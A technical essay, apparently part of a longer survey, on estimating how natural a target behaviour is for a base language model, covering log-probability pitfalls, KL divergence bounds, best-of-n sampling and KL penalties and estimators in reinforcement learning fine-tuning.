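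The same thing happens in natural text. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated why perplexity on long documents is a poor guide to how well models use them. They computed each token's log-probability twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it. In a collection of government reports, the longer context raised the log-probability of fewer than 10% of tokens by more than 2 nats. Ordinary perplexity did not correlate with scores on a long-context benchmark, but perplexity on the tokens that depended on the long context had a correlation of −0.96 with those scores.

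Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal is in the Steps*, tested average log-probability as a measure of naturalness for training data. They collected correct solutions to math problems from three "teacher" models and fine-tuned smaller, already instruction-tuned "student" models on them. The measure worked well when all solutions came from one teacher. With solutions from QwQ-32B, a student reached 38.2% accuracy after training on the third to which it had assigned the highest average log-probability, and 32.0% after training on the third with the lowest.

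Average log-probability failed as a way to compare solutions from different teachers. Qwen3-32B's solutions had the highest average log-probability and produced the worst students. When Just and colleagues chose one solution per problem from all three teachers, the largest student reached 63.2% with the most likely solutions and 65.1% with random ones. One reason is that long solutions contain a lot of predictable filler, such as "Okay" and "So". Filler accounted for 42% of the summed token probability, compared with 31% for mathematical content.

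A decisive choice is better scored by writing two responses that differ only in that choice and subtracting their total log-probabilities. The 10-nat difference then stays the same however long the response is. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to four base models, using sentence pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and measured how much of the difference in perplexity came from the words that differed. On two tests of grammar and one of stereotypes, these words explained at most about half of it. The rest came from other tokens, including the final period in some models. A researcher should therefore compare whole responses and not just the word that seems decisive.

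Many behaviors also have no decisive word. Prins and colleagues make this point about stereotypes, whose meaning depends on the whole sentence, and it also applies to a tone or a style of reasoning. Methods for finding important tokens automatically may not transfer between tasks either. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried Fang and colleagues' measure on much shorter texts when comparing styles of step-by-step reasoning. The measure's rank correlation was 0.60 or 0.62, depending on the settings, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

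### A beginning the model would not have written

When a model scores a text, it computes each token's probability given the preceding tokens in that text, even if it would never have written them itself. The product of all these probabilities correctly gives the probability of the whole text, but looking only at the later ones can overstate how likely the model is to produce the behavior. If a model gives the right final answer a probability of 0.95 after a correct derivation, but writes such a derivation once in 10,000 attempts, the probability that it reaches the answer that way is 0.000095.

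Just and colleagues give the example "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3", in which the model assigns the first "3" a probability of 4.9% and the second 97.7%. The second is more likely because repeating a mistake already in the text is the natural continuation, not because the model has become more confident in the arithmetic. In a real solution that calculated 177 three times, the probability of the last digit rose from 16.0% to 90.4% and then to 99.99%.

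The next token usually becomes easier to predict as a response goes on. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When they replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own output. High probabilities late in a response are therefore weak evidence that the model would have reached that point on its own.

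Beginnings that a student model would not have written also cause practical problems when it is trained on a teacher model's solutions. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) distinguishes solutions that lead to the right answer from solutions that the student could plausibly have written itself, step by step. If the teacher's style is foreign to the student, small deviations accumulate over a long solution, and the student ends up in situations that its training examples never covered. This may partly explain why LLaMA-3.1-8B, before fine-tuning, assigned high probability to the tokens of mathematical training answers but failed nearly all the test problems.

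The most reliable fix is to let the model write the whole response and check the result. Just and colleagues offer a partial alternative for targets that are too rare to sample. They score each step of a solution given only the problem and a few preceding steps, and count every step equally regardless of length. This score ranked the three teachers correctly, and solutions chosen with it brought the largest student to 72.6%. However, it misses inconsistencies between steps that are far apart, so steps that follow correctly from an early mistake can still score well. A model may also assign a high likelihood to each step without ever producing the steps together in the right order.

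### Describing a trait and showing it

The likelihood of the sentence "I always admit my mistakes", spoken by an assistant, measures how natural it is for a base model to claim honesty, which can differ from how natural it is for the model to be honest. The sentence will probably score well, because it is fluent and many people have written something like it. Suppose a model completes the claim in 90% of samples, but admits a mistake in only 5% of dialogues where the assistant has just made one. The negative log-likelihood is then 0.1 nats for the claim and 3.0 nats for the admission.

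Holtzman and colleagues remark that language models learn what people are likely to write, which is different from what is plausible or true. Likelihood can therefore make a trait look less natural than it is. For example, people seldom mention that they answer in the language of the question, so a sentence describing this habit may be improbable even though nearly every dialogue in the training data shows it.

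To avoid the problem, researchers can put the model in situations that call for the trait and count how often it appears. To measure honesty about mistakes, they would prompt the model with dialogues that contain a mistake and count the responses that correct it. The estimate depends on the situations chosen, because a model may admit errors in arithmetic but defend errors of judgment. A single response also can't show traits such as persistence, which appear only over many steps. Prins and colleagues warn that people tend to read their own expectations into a model's output, and a response may correct a mistake for reasons unrelated to honesty.

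### Generic and repetitive text

Some texts have a high likelihood in almost any context. Holtzman and colleagues mention "I don't know", which often has a high probability as the answer to a question, whether or not the model could have answered it. If a researcher uses such a text to represent a target behavior, such as admitting uncertainty when the evidence is poor, its likelihood will mostly reflect how common the phrase is.

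Repetition has a similar effect on averages. Suppose a 20-token sentence has a surprisal of 30 nats the first time it appears and 1 nat each time the model repeats it. The average is 1.5 nats per token for one occurrence and about 0.2 for ten. The longer text is less probable, since its total surprisal is 39 nats rather than 30, but its lower average makes it look far more natural. Just and colleagues found that the solutions with the highest average log-probability often repeated earlier steps and values. A student model trained on them had a lower training loss than one trained on solutions chosen step by step, but it solved fewer new problems.

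Scoring steps separately does not remove the preference for predictable text. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) argues that choosing reasoning steps to which the student assigns high probability discards the teacher's most valuable contributions, such as an unexpected way of dividing up a problem. On this view, some of the least natural steps are the most useful to train on.

PMI corrects for generic text by giving a low score to phrases that are likely after any prompt. However, it also penalizes behaviors that really are common. Suppose a stock refusal has a log-probability of −5 after a harmful request and −6 after a neutral prompt, while an elaborate refusal has −40 and −60. PMI is 1 nat for the stock refusal and 20 for the elaborate one, although the model is e³⁵ times more likely to write the stock refusal after the harmful request. PMI is therefore useful for checking whether a response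 is related to its prompt, but a person or a judge model still has to decide whether the response shows the behavior.

The table lists the errors, the direction in which each one usually distorts the estimate, and the best available remedy.

| Error | Target looks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one long response | Too remote | Sample responses and count the behavior |
| Scoring one wording of many | Too remote | Count every response that shows the behavior |
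| Leaving out the context | Too remote | Measure with and without an ordinary instruction |
| Averaging over tokens | Too close | Compare total log-probabilities of two responses that differ in the decisive choice |
| Scoring only what follows a correct beginning | Too close | Let the model write the whole response |
| Scoring a description of the trait | Usually too close | Use situations that call for the trait |
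| Scoring generic or repetitive text | Too close | Compare with a neutral prompt and check what the response does |

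## KL divergence as the distance training must travel

Prior likelihood depends only on the model before training. KL divergence compares two policies, in this case the tuned policy π and the reference policy π₀ from which training started. For a prompt x,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) × ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], summing over all responses y.

The logarithm compares how likely the two policies are to give a response, and the sum averages this log ratio over the tuned policy's responses. The result is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. At 3 nats, a response from the tuned policy is typically about 20 times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy.

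### Two directions

Swapping the two policies changes the result. Suppose that the reference policy shows a behavior once in a million responses and that training raises the rate to 50%. If only the presence of the behavior matters, there are two outcomes, and the divergence of the tuned policy relative to the reference policy is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.000001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.999999) = 6.21 nats.

The divergence of the reference policy relative to the tuned policy is only 0.69 nats. If the behavior had started at one in a thousand, this figure would still be 0.69, while the divergence of the tuned policy relative to the reference policy would be 2.76. The 0.69 hardly changes because it averages over the reference policy's responses, which almost never show the behavior, so it mainly reflects that training halved the probability of everything else. A measure of how natural a target is therefore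 has to use the divergence of the tuned policy relative to the reference policy, which is also the direction of the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning. From here on, "KL" alone means this direction.

Authors use "forward KL" and "reverse KL" inconsistently, so the name alone does not identify the direction. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses "forward KL" for the divergence of the reference policy relative to the tuned policy. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) uses both names for the opposite direction, the divergence of a new policy relative to the original model.

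KL also does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the divergences of two successive training stages can add up to less than the divergence from start to finish. Raising a behavior's probability from 1% to 10% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.14 nats, and raising it from 10% to 90% requires at least 1.76. Going from 1% to 90% requires at least 3.82, about twice the sum of the two stages. Reinforcement learning often starts from a supervised fine-tune, so the KL from that starting point can be small even when the KL from the base model is much larger.

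### Tokens, responses and prompts

A response's log-ratio, like its log-probability, is a sum over tokens. KL for whole responses is therefore the sum, over all positions, of the average KL between the two models' next-token distributions. The average is over prefixes sampled from the tuned policy, so comparing the models on a fixed set of texts from another source gives a different figure.

A KL of 10 nats over 200-token responses averages 0.05 nats per token. Small shifts at every token or one large shift at a single token could produce this figure. Total KL also tends to grow with length. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph reasoning task and found that the KL between the data and the trained model grew in proportion to sequence length. A KL figure is hard to interpret unless its author states whether it is per token or per response.

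Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so researchers estimate KL from samples. The simplest method samples responses from the tuned policy and averages their log-ratios. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that it can even be negative. In the two-outcome example, a response with the behavior has a log-ratio of 13.1 and one without it has −0.69, so a small sample with no instances of the behavior would give an estimate of −0.69. The paper proposes computing the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response, instead of using only the sampled token. This estimate is still correct on average, never has a higher variance than the simple one, and cannot be negative.

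KL also depends on the prompts. Researchers usually average it over a stated set, and *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way. Suppose that safety training produces a KL of 5 nats on harmful requests and 0 on all others. The average is 5 nats on a test set of harmful requests, but 0.05 nats on ordinary traffic if 1% of it is harmful. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on prompts from the new task, because a large model has too many earlier tasks to cover.

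### Distance in weights

KL compares the outputs of two models, which can be close even when their weights are far apart, and vice versa. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer together with their connections changes many weights but no output probabilities, so the KL is zero. Conversely, adding 10 to a token's score before the network converts scores to probabilities multiplies that token's odds by about 22,000.

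Even counting how many weights changed can mislead. Earlier work reported that reinforcement learning changes relatively few weights. In their own experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a number format so coarse that rounding cancels small updates. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer confined to a few weights.

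### The least KL that makes a behavior certain

Let B be the set of responses that show the behavior, and let p be the probability that the reference policy gives to B on some prompt. A policy that always shows the behavior gives only responses in B. The reference probability of each such response is the probability of the behavior times the probability of that response given the behavior:

π₀(y) = p × π₀(y | B).

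The log-ratio therefore splits into two parts,

ln [π(y) / π₀(y)] = ln [π(y) / π₀(y | B)] − ln p,

and averaging over the tuned policy's responses gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ π₀(· | B)) − ln p.

The term −ln p is the same for every policy that always shows the behavior. The other term is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if π equals π₀(· | B), the reference policy conditioned on the behavior. The minimum KL is therefore −ln p. Shenfeld and colleagues give this proof for tasks in which a response either succeeds or fails.

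Anyone can sample from the conditioned policy without training by drawing responses from the reference policy until one shows the behavior. This takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the behavior's probability under the reference policy. If that probability is one in a million, making the behavior certain requires a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats. Khalifa and colleagues tried to make GPT-2, an early language model, include a particular word in every text. "US" originally appeared in 0.7% of its texts and "amusing" in 0.006%, so the minimum divergence is 5.0 nats for "US" and 9.7 for "amusing".

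These figures are for whole responses and do not grow with length. A total of 13.8 nats is 0.07 nats per token over 200 tokens and 0.007 over 2,000, so dividing by length would make the same target look ten times closer in a model that writes the longer answers.

### The least KL for a lower rate

Developers often need a behavior to be frequent but not certain. For a policy that shows it at rate q, the same kind of split gives

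KL(π ‖ π₀) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] + q × K₁ + (1 − q) × K₀.

K₁ is the KL between the two policies when both are restricted to responses that show the behavior, and K₀ is the KL when both are restricted to all other responses. Both are zero if training changes only how often the behavior occurs. The minimum KL is then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The nearest policy multiplies the probability of every response with the behavior by q/p and the probability of every other response by (1 − q)/(1 − p). To raise a one-in-a-million behavior to 50%, it makes each response with the behavior 500,000 times as likely and every other response half as likely. Khalifa and colleagues use a more general version that handles several requirements at once. In one experiment, they started from a GPT-2 model that had been fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies and wrote about women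 7.4% of the time. Raising this to 50% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.65 nats from that model.

The table gives the minimum KL in nats for several starting rates and required rates.

| Rate before training | 10% required | 50% required | 90% required | 100% required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 6.21 | 12.11 | 13.82 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.76 | 5.89 | 6.91 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
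| 1 in 10 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.30 |

On a single prompt and for a fixed required rate, a lower prior likelihood always means a higher minimum KL, so the two measures rank targets identically and differ only in units. They can disagree when the required rates differ. For example, bringing a one-in-a-million behavior to 10% requires a minimum KL of 1.06 nats, less than the 1.76 nats for bringing a one-in-ten behavior to 90%. They can also disagree when a behavior's rate varies between prompts.

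### Refusal on easy and hard prompts

If the refusal rates on harmful requests in *Base LLMs refuse too* count as probabilities, the rise from 48% in base models to 90% in their chat versions costs at least

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.48) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.52) = 0.40 nats.

This calculation uses only the average refusal rates, and accounting for differences between prompts can only raise the result. Whether a response is a refusal gives some evidence of which policy wrote it, and knowing the prompt as well can give more. Pooling the refusals discards the prompt, and discarding information never increases KL divergence, so the average KL over prompts is at least the 0.40 nats calculated from the pooled refusals. The two are equal only if all prompts share one refusal rate before training and one rate after it.

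The difference can be large. Suppose the base model refuses half of the requests with probability 0.86 and the other half with probability 0.10, which averages 48%, and training raises both to 0.90. The KL divergence is 0.007 nats on the first half and 1.76 on the second, for an average of 0.88. In a more extreme case, the base model always refuses 48 of 100 requests and refuses each of the other 52 once in a thousand tries. If training makes refusal certain on 42 of those 52 and changes nothing else, the average divergence over all 100 requests is 2.9 nats.

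The published shares are not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. They come from greedy decoding, so a refusal counts the same whether its probability was 0.4 or 0.999, and they are averages over three models. The minimum for any one model's chat training could be much larger than the bound of 0.40 nats.

### Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling helps to show how much selection a given number of nats corresponds to. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward function and keeps the highest-scoring one. The KL of the resulting policy relative to the reference policy is at most

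ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from each response's rank u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. If no single response has a noticeable probability and there are no ties, the rank of a random response is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so its log-ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the best of n, ln u averages −1/n, so the average log-ratio is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula. It gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000.

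Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound and can be far too high. Suppose a model has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n becomes nearly certain to return the good one. The true KL never exceeds −ln(1/2), or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit. The formula is usually accurate for long texts with distinct scores. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats.

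A yes-or-no behavior is more like the two-response example. If the reward is 1 for showing the behavior and 0 otherwise, with ties broken at random, best-of-n raises the behavior's rate from p to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. It raises the probability of every response with the behavior by the same factor, so it gives the nearest policy with that rate. With n = 4, a refusal rate of 48% rises to 93%. The KL divergence is 0.47 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. Raising a one-in-a-million behavior to a 50% rate takes about 693,000 samples, for which the formula gives 12.4 nats, twice the true KL divergence of 6.2.

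Best-of-n also shows how much the direction of KL matters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n on the KL divergence of the reference policy relative to the best-of-n policy, which is 12.2 nats for n = 16. KL in this direction averages over the reference policy's responses, including the poor ones that best-of-16 almost never keeps.

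### Why training usually travels further

Among the policies that show the behavior at the required rate, one has the smallest KL from the reference policy. Any other such policy's KL from the reference is that minimum plus its KL from this closest policy. Khalifa and colleagues call this the Pythagorean identity. The excess over the minimum comes from changes that the target did not require.

In an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, a network had to label images of handwritten digits, and any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct. The pretraining labels were random digits of the correct parity, so an ideal network would give each of the five acceptable labels a probability of 1/5. It would already meet the target without any further training, at a KL divergence of zero. One set of fine-tuning labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Learning these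 perfectly would take the network to a KL divergence of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, from its pretrained state without making it more accurate.

Supervised fine-tuning of language models can have the same effect. Its objective moves the policy closer to the training answers and has no term that keeps it close to the reference policy. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, note that with one answer per prompt, nothing in the objective supports other correct answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 62.4% and lowered the entropy of its final answers over repeated samples from 2.45 to 0.85. We would expect some decline, since a more accurate model gives fewer different wrong answers. However, reinforcement learning reached 63.5% accuracy with an entropy of 1.35, so supervised fine-tuning narrowed the answers more than the gain in accuracy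 required.

Training on a reward that ignores the reference policy can also move a model far from it. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, plain reinforcement learning soon satisfied the requirements, but the KL from GPT-2 became very large and the text repetitive. One variant, trained to write very positive texts, produced the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism in all 10,000 samples. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends toward solutions near the starting policy, but their proof relies on conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

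The nearest policy may also be hard for a network to learn. To follow it exactly, the network has to adjust each token according to how the rest of the response is likely to turn out:

π₀(next token | text so far, B) = π₀(next token | text so far) × P(B | text so far and next token) / P(B | text so far).

Here P(B | …) is the chance that the reference policy, continuing from that point, would show the behavior. For a text that must include "amusing", the network has to estimate at every token whether the word is still likely to appear. Khalifa and colleagues trained directly toward the nearest policy. Their method stayed closer to GPT-2 than the alternatives did, but after 30,000 steps it still did not meet the requirements in every text.

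The excess can be large in actual training runs. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) trained an instruction-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters to follow precise instructions. The KL was 2.6 nats after reinforcement learning and 61.1 after supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers. These figures are for the KL of the starting policy relative to the trained one, so they are not directly comparable with −ln p. Still, raising the success rate from 1% to 99% on every prompt requires only 4.5 nats in either direction. On an arithmetic puzzle, even reinforcement learning reached 70.6 nats, and supervised fine-tuning reached 1,254.7.

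They also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own correct answers. These are effectively samples from the starting policy conditioned on success, which is the nearest policy that always succeeds. Even so, the KL on the instruction task was 52.4 nats. One likely reason is that the model learned the particular answers in the training set, at most five per prompt, rather than the whole distribution they came from. Training on samples from the nearest policy therefore does not guarantee that the model ends up close to that policy.

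### Three meanings of "the KL of a target"

A statement that a target is so many nats from the base model can refer to three different policies:

- **The nearest policy that shows the behavior.** If a base model refuses a request 48% of the time, certain refusal is 0.73 nats away. This depends only on the behavior, the required rate, the prompts and the reference policy.
- **One fully specified policy.** Always giving one particular refusal, to which the base model assigns a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, is 100 nats away. Imitating another model exactly is also a target of this kind, and its KL includes that model's wording and formatting.
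- **The policy that a given run reaches.** This depends on the data, training method, learning rate and number of steps as well, and nobody can measure it until the run has taken place.

The relevant KL for measuring naturalness is that of the satisfactory policy nearest to the base model, which can be calculated from the prior likelihoods on the individual prompts. A developer who wants to copy another model and has access to its probabilities can also estimate that model's KL from the base model before training, by sampling its responses. The KL of a finished run is useful for studying side effects, but a high value is weak evidence that the target was unnatural. For example, the instruction-following run that ended 61 nats from its starting point may have had a satisfactory policy within a few nats.

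## What a KL penalty in reinforcement learning makes affordable

To keep a policy from drifting too far, many reinforcement learning recipes subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reference policy. For a single prompt, training then maximizes

J(π) = (average reward of π's responses) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a policy that diverges by 5 nats needs at least 0.5 more reward on average to offset the penalty. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

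### The best policy and its value

The policy that maximizes this objective is the reference policy with each response reweighted according to its reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), summing over all responses y.

The normalizing constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β ln [π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z.

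Putting this into the objective and combining the two log-ratios gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The last term is zero when π equals π* and lowers the objective otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum, where the objective equals β ln Z. Responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) points out. If the reference policy writes short refusals twice as often as long ones and both earn the same reward, the optimal policy also writes short ones twice as often.

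Z depends only on the reference policy, the rewards and β, so a developer can in principle calculate before training what ideal training would achieve.

### Reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. Training is then a form of variational inference, which adjusts a model to approximate a posterior that nobody can calculate directly. The penalty sets the strength of the update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update and no penalty as an infinite one, which treats the reward as absolute truth.

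Korbak and colleagues use this Bayesian view to explain why the objective includes a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response or responses with the highest reward. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective doesn't reward variety. They also argue that the Bayesian view distinguishes choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly.

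If the target is a posterior, sampling methods can reach it without training the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) treats a fixed model, accessible only through its public interface, as the prior. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a small trained model to predict how much reward each will earn, and periodically drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones. On shopping, science and crafting tasks, it did better than prompting, and with enough computation it also beat reinforcement learning applied to models whose parameters could be changed.

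Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading offers little guidance on how to choose settings such as β, even though how common a rare behavior becomes depends heavily on β.

### The price of a one-in-a-million behavior

Suppose that a response earns a reward of 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, and that the reference policy shows the behavior with probability p. Then Z = 1 − p + p × exp(1/β), and the optimum shows the behavior at the rate

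q = p × exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p × exp(1/β)).

In terms of odds, the formula is simpler:

q/(1 − q) = exp(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

The penalty thus allows training to multiply the odds of the behavior by exp(1/β), however rare it was. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which raises the rate of a one-in-a-million behavior to 2.2%. At β = 0.05 it is about 485 million, which raises the same behavior's rate to 99.8%.

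The rate passes 50% when the odds reach 1, which happens at

1/β = ln[(1 − p)/p].

For a one-in-a-million behavior, the right-hand side is 13.8, so the crossover is at β = 0.072. The value 13.8 is almost the same as −ln p, the minimum KL in nats for making the behavior certain, because the crossover falls about where the penalty for certainty equals the reward of 1. That penalty is 1.38 at β = 0.1, which is more than the reward, and 0.69 at β = 0.05, which is less.

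| Rate before training | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.05 | β at which the optimum is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% | 0.072 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.9% | 95.7% | over 99.9% | 0.145 |
| 1 in 100 | 60.0% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 0.218 |
| 1 in 10 | 94.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.455 |

At β = 0.2, behaviors that differ in naturalness occur at very different rates after training, while at β = 0.05 even the rarest behavior in the table occurs almost every time. Dymetman (2026) derives the same formulas in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and suggests that developers choose the rate they want and calculate β from it. A target of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Comparing two base models at the same β therefore mixes up each model's initial success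 rate with how hard training pushed it.

The penalty's effect also depends on whether the reference policy stays fixed. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* considers repeated rounds of training where the optimal policy from each round becomes the reference for the next. Each round multiplies the odds by exp(1/β), so two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same result as one at β = 0.05. The probability of the one-in-a-million behavior rises to 2.2% in the first round and 99.8% in the second, even though the penalty in each round seems restrictive.

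### How close training gets to the optimum

All of these rates describe an ideal policy. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) measured how far real training falls short of it. They proved that the optimal policy's gain in reward equals β times the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between it and the reference policy. They also showed how to estimate both the gain and the KL from the reference policy's samples, usually with about 1,000 per prompt. The estimates give a curve of the most reward any policy can earn at each KL divergence from the reference policy.

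The experiments started from supervised fine-tuned models and covered two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. Best-of-n sampling came close to the curve's limit at every KL divergence from the starting model. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed far below it even with the best settings from an extensive search. Real training therefore needs more nats of KL divergence for the same improvement than the formula predicts, so the calculated figure is a minimum. The estimates would also miss behaviors too rare to appear in the samples, and training could not reinforce those behaviors either.

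Dymetman distinguishes two reasons why training may miss the optimum. The network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, or the optimizer may not find the best policy that the network can represent. He illustrates the first with strings of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, where the reward is 1 if the last digit matches the first. The base model succeeds about 35% of the time. The trained policy could see only the second digit, not the first, when it chose the last. At β = 0.1 it nearly always succeeded, but 97% of the strings it wrote were 000. The ideal policy would give about 49% of its probability to six valid strings that the trained policy almost never wrote.

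In this example, the formula predicts the success rate well but the rest of the distribution badly. A weak penalty makes this kind of collapse more likely, because a small gain in success then outweighs a large loss of variety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also treats the narrow output of models after reinforcement learning as a departure from the Bayesian ideal and a sign that there may be more important ones.

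### Recipes with and without the penalty

The penalty has become much less common since its introduction. According to Lambert, the first work to fine-tune language models on human preferences set a target for the KL and adjusted β by up to 2% per update instead of fixing it. β rose when the KL was above the target and fell when it was below. This method sets the total KL rather than the penalty per nat. If the KL is limited to 6.2 nats, a behavior with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model can appear at most about half the time, whatever the reward.

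Later recipes mostly used a small fixed β. The training library open-instruct, for instance, has a setting of 0.05. At that value, a reward of 1 would make a one-in-a-million behavior almost certain if training reached the optimum.

Many recent recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped it to help the models learn more, and that the same has happened in training for long tasks with tools. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have no reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they set β to 0. *DeepTool* (2026), on reasoning with tools, includes the KL term in its training formula but gives it a coefficient of 0.0, so a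 KL term in a paper's formula is weak evidence that training penalized distance from the reference policy.

Some have dropped the KL penalty, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, keeps it and varies its strength by subject. Training on mathematics can work better with a weak penalty or none.

One reason for the change is that a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a model trained on human preferences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that when the reward overrates a response, the optimal policy multiplies that response's probability by an extra factor of exp(error/β), before normalization. An error of 0.5 gives a factor of 12 at β = 0.2 and 22,000 at β = 0.05. A developer with a nearly error-free reward can therefore use a much weaker penalty.

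Another reason is that long tasks cause a different problem. The copy of the model that generates the samples is often slightly older than the copy that learns from them, or runs on different software. Lambert describes newer methods that limit the gap between these two copies, but limiting that gap doesn't limit the distance from the base model.

Without a KL penalty, all policies that always earn the full reward are equally good, and nothing explicitly penalizes outputs that were rare under the starting model. Training often stays fairly close to that model anyway because it learns from the model's own samples, and stopping early also limits how far it moves. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which adding an explicit penalty gave no more true reward than training without one and stopping at the same KL divergence, although the penalty did raise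 the score from the imperfect reward model used in training.

### Errors in applying it

Even where developers use the penalty, their code may not implement it as written in the objective. The code must estimate the KL from sampled tokens. Let ρ be a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. The estimator K1 is the log-ratio −ln ρ. K3 is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, which has the same average but is less noisy and never negative. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, as is usual with PPO, or add it to the loss that training minimizes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential reasoning model, identifies this choice as a key difference between PPO and GRPO.

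Whether the KL penalty goes in the loss or the reward matters because the software differentiates the loss but treats the reward as a fixed number. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works out the average update for all four combinations of placement and estimator, and tests them on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

- **K1 in the reward** was the only combination with the correct gradient, and training was stable.
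- **K1 in the loss** exerts no pull toward the reference policy. The reference probabilities do not depend on the parameters in training, so they drop out of the gradient, and what remains averages to zero. It adds noise, and some runs became unstable.
- **K3 in the reward** has a biased gradient, and training partly or completely collapsed.
- **K3 in the loss**, the usual choice with GRPO, is also biased but was stable.

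The bias of the GRPO version makes the penalty discourage rare behaviors much less than the stated objective would. Shah and colleagues show that its average update penalizes KL in the opposite direction, that of the reference policy relative to the trained one, token by token. Suppose that a single token decides whether a response shows the behavior, which has probability p under the reference policy and q under the trained one. For small p, the penalty is then about −β ln(1 − q), which hardly depends on p, and the reward minus this penalty is highest at q = 1 − β. At β = 0.1, the best rate for a one-in-a-million behavior is about 90%, instead of 2.2% under the stated objective. The behavior's rarity therefore has almost no effect on the best rate, provided that training samples the behavior often enough to learn from it.

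The correct version also produced better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0% on a mathematics test with K1 in the reward and 61.3% with K3 in the loss. On college physics, which was not part of the training, it scored 50.8% and 42.9% respectively. Both versions did better with a lower β. However, when the samples came from outdated copies of the model, training was unstable without a penalty, and either version stabilized it at β = 0.005.

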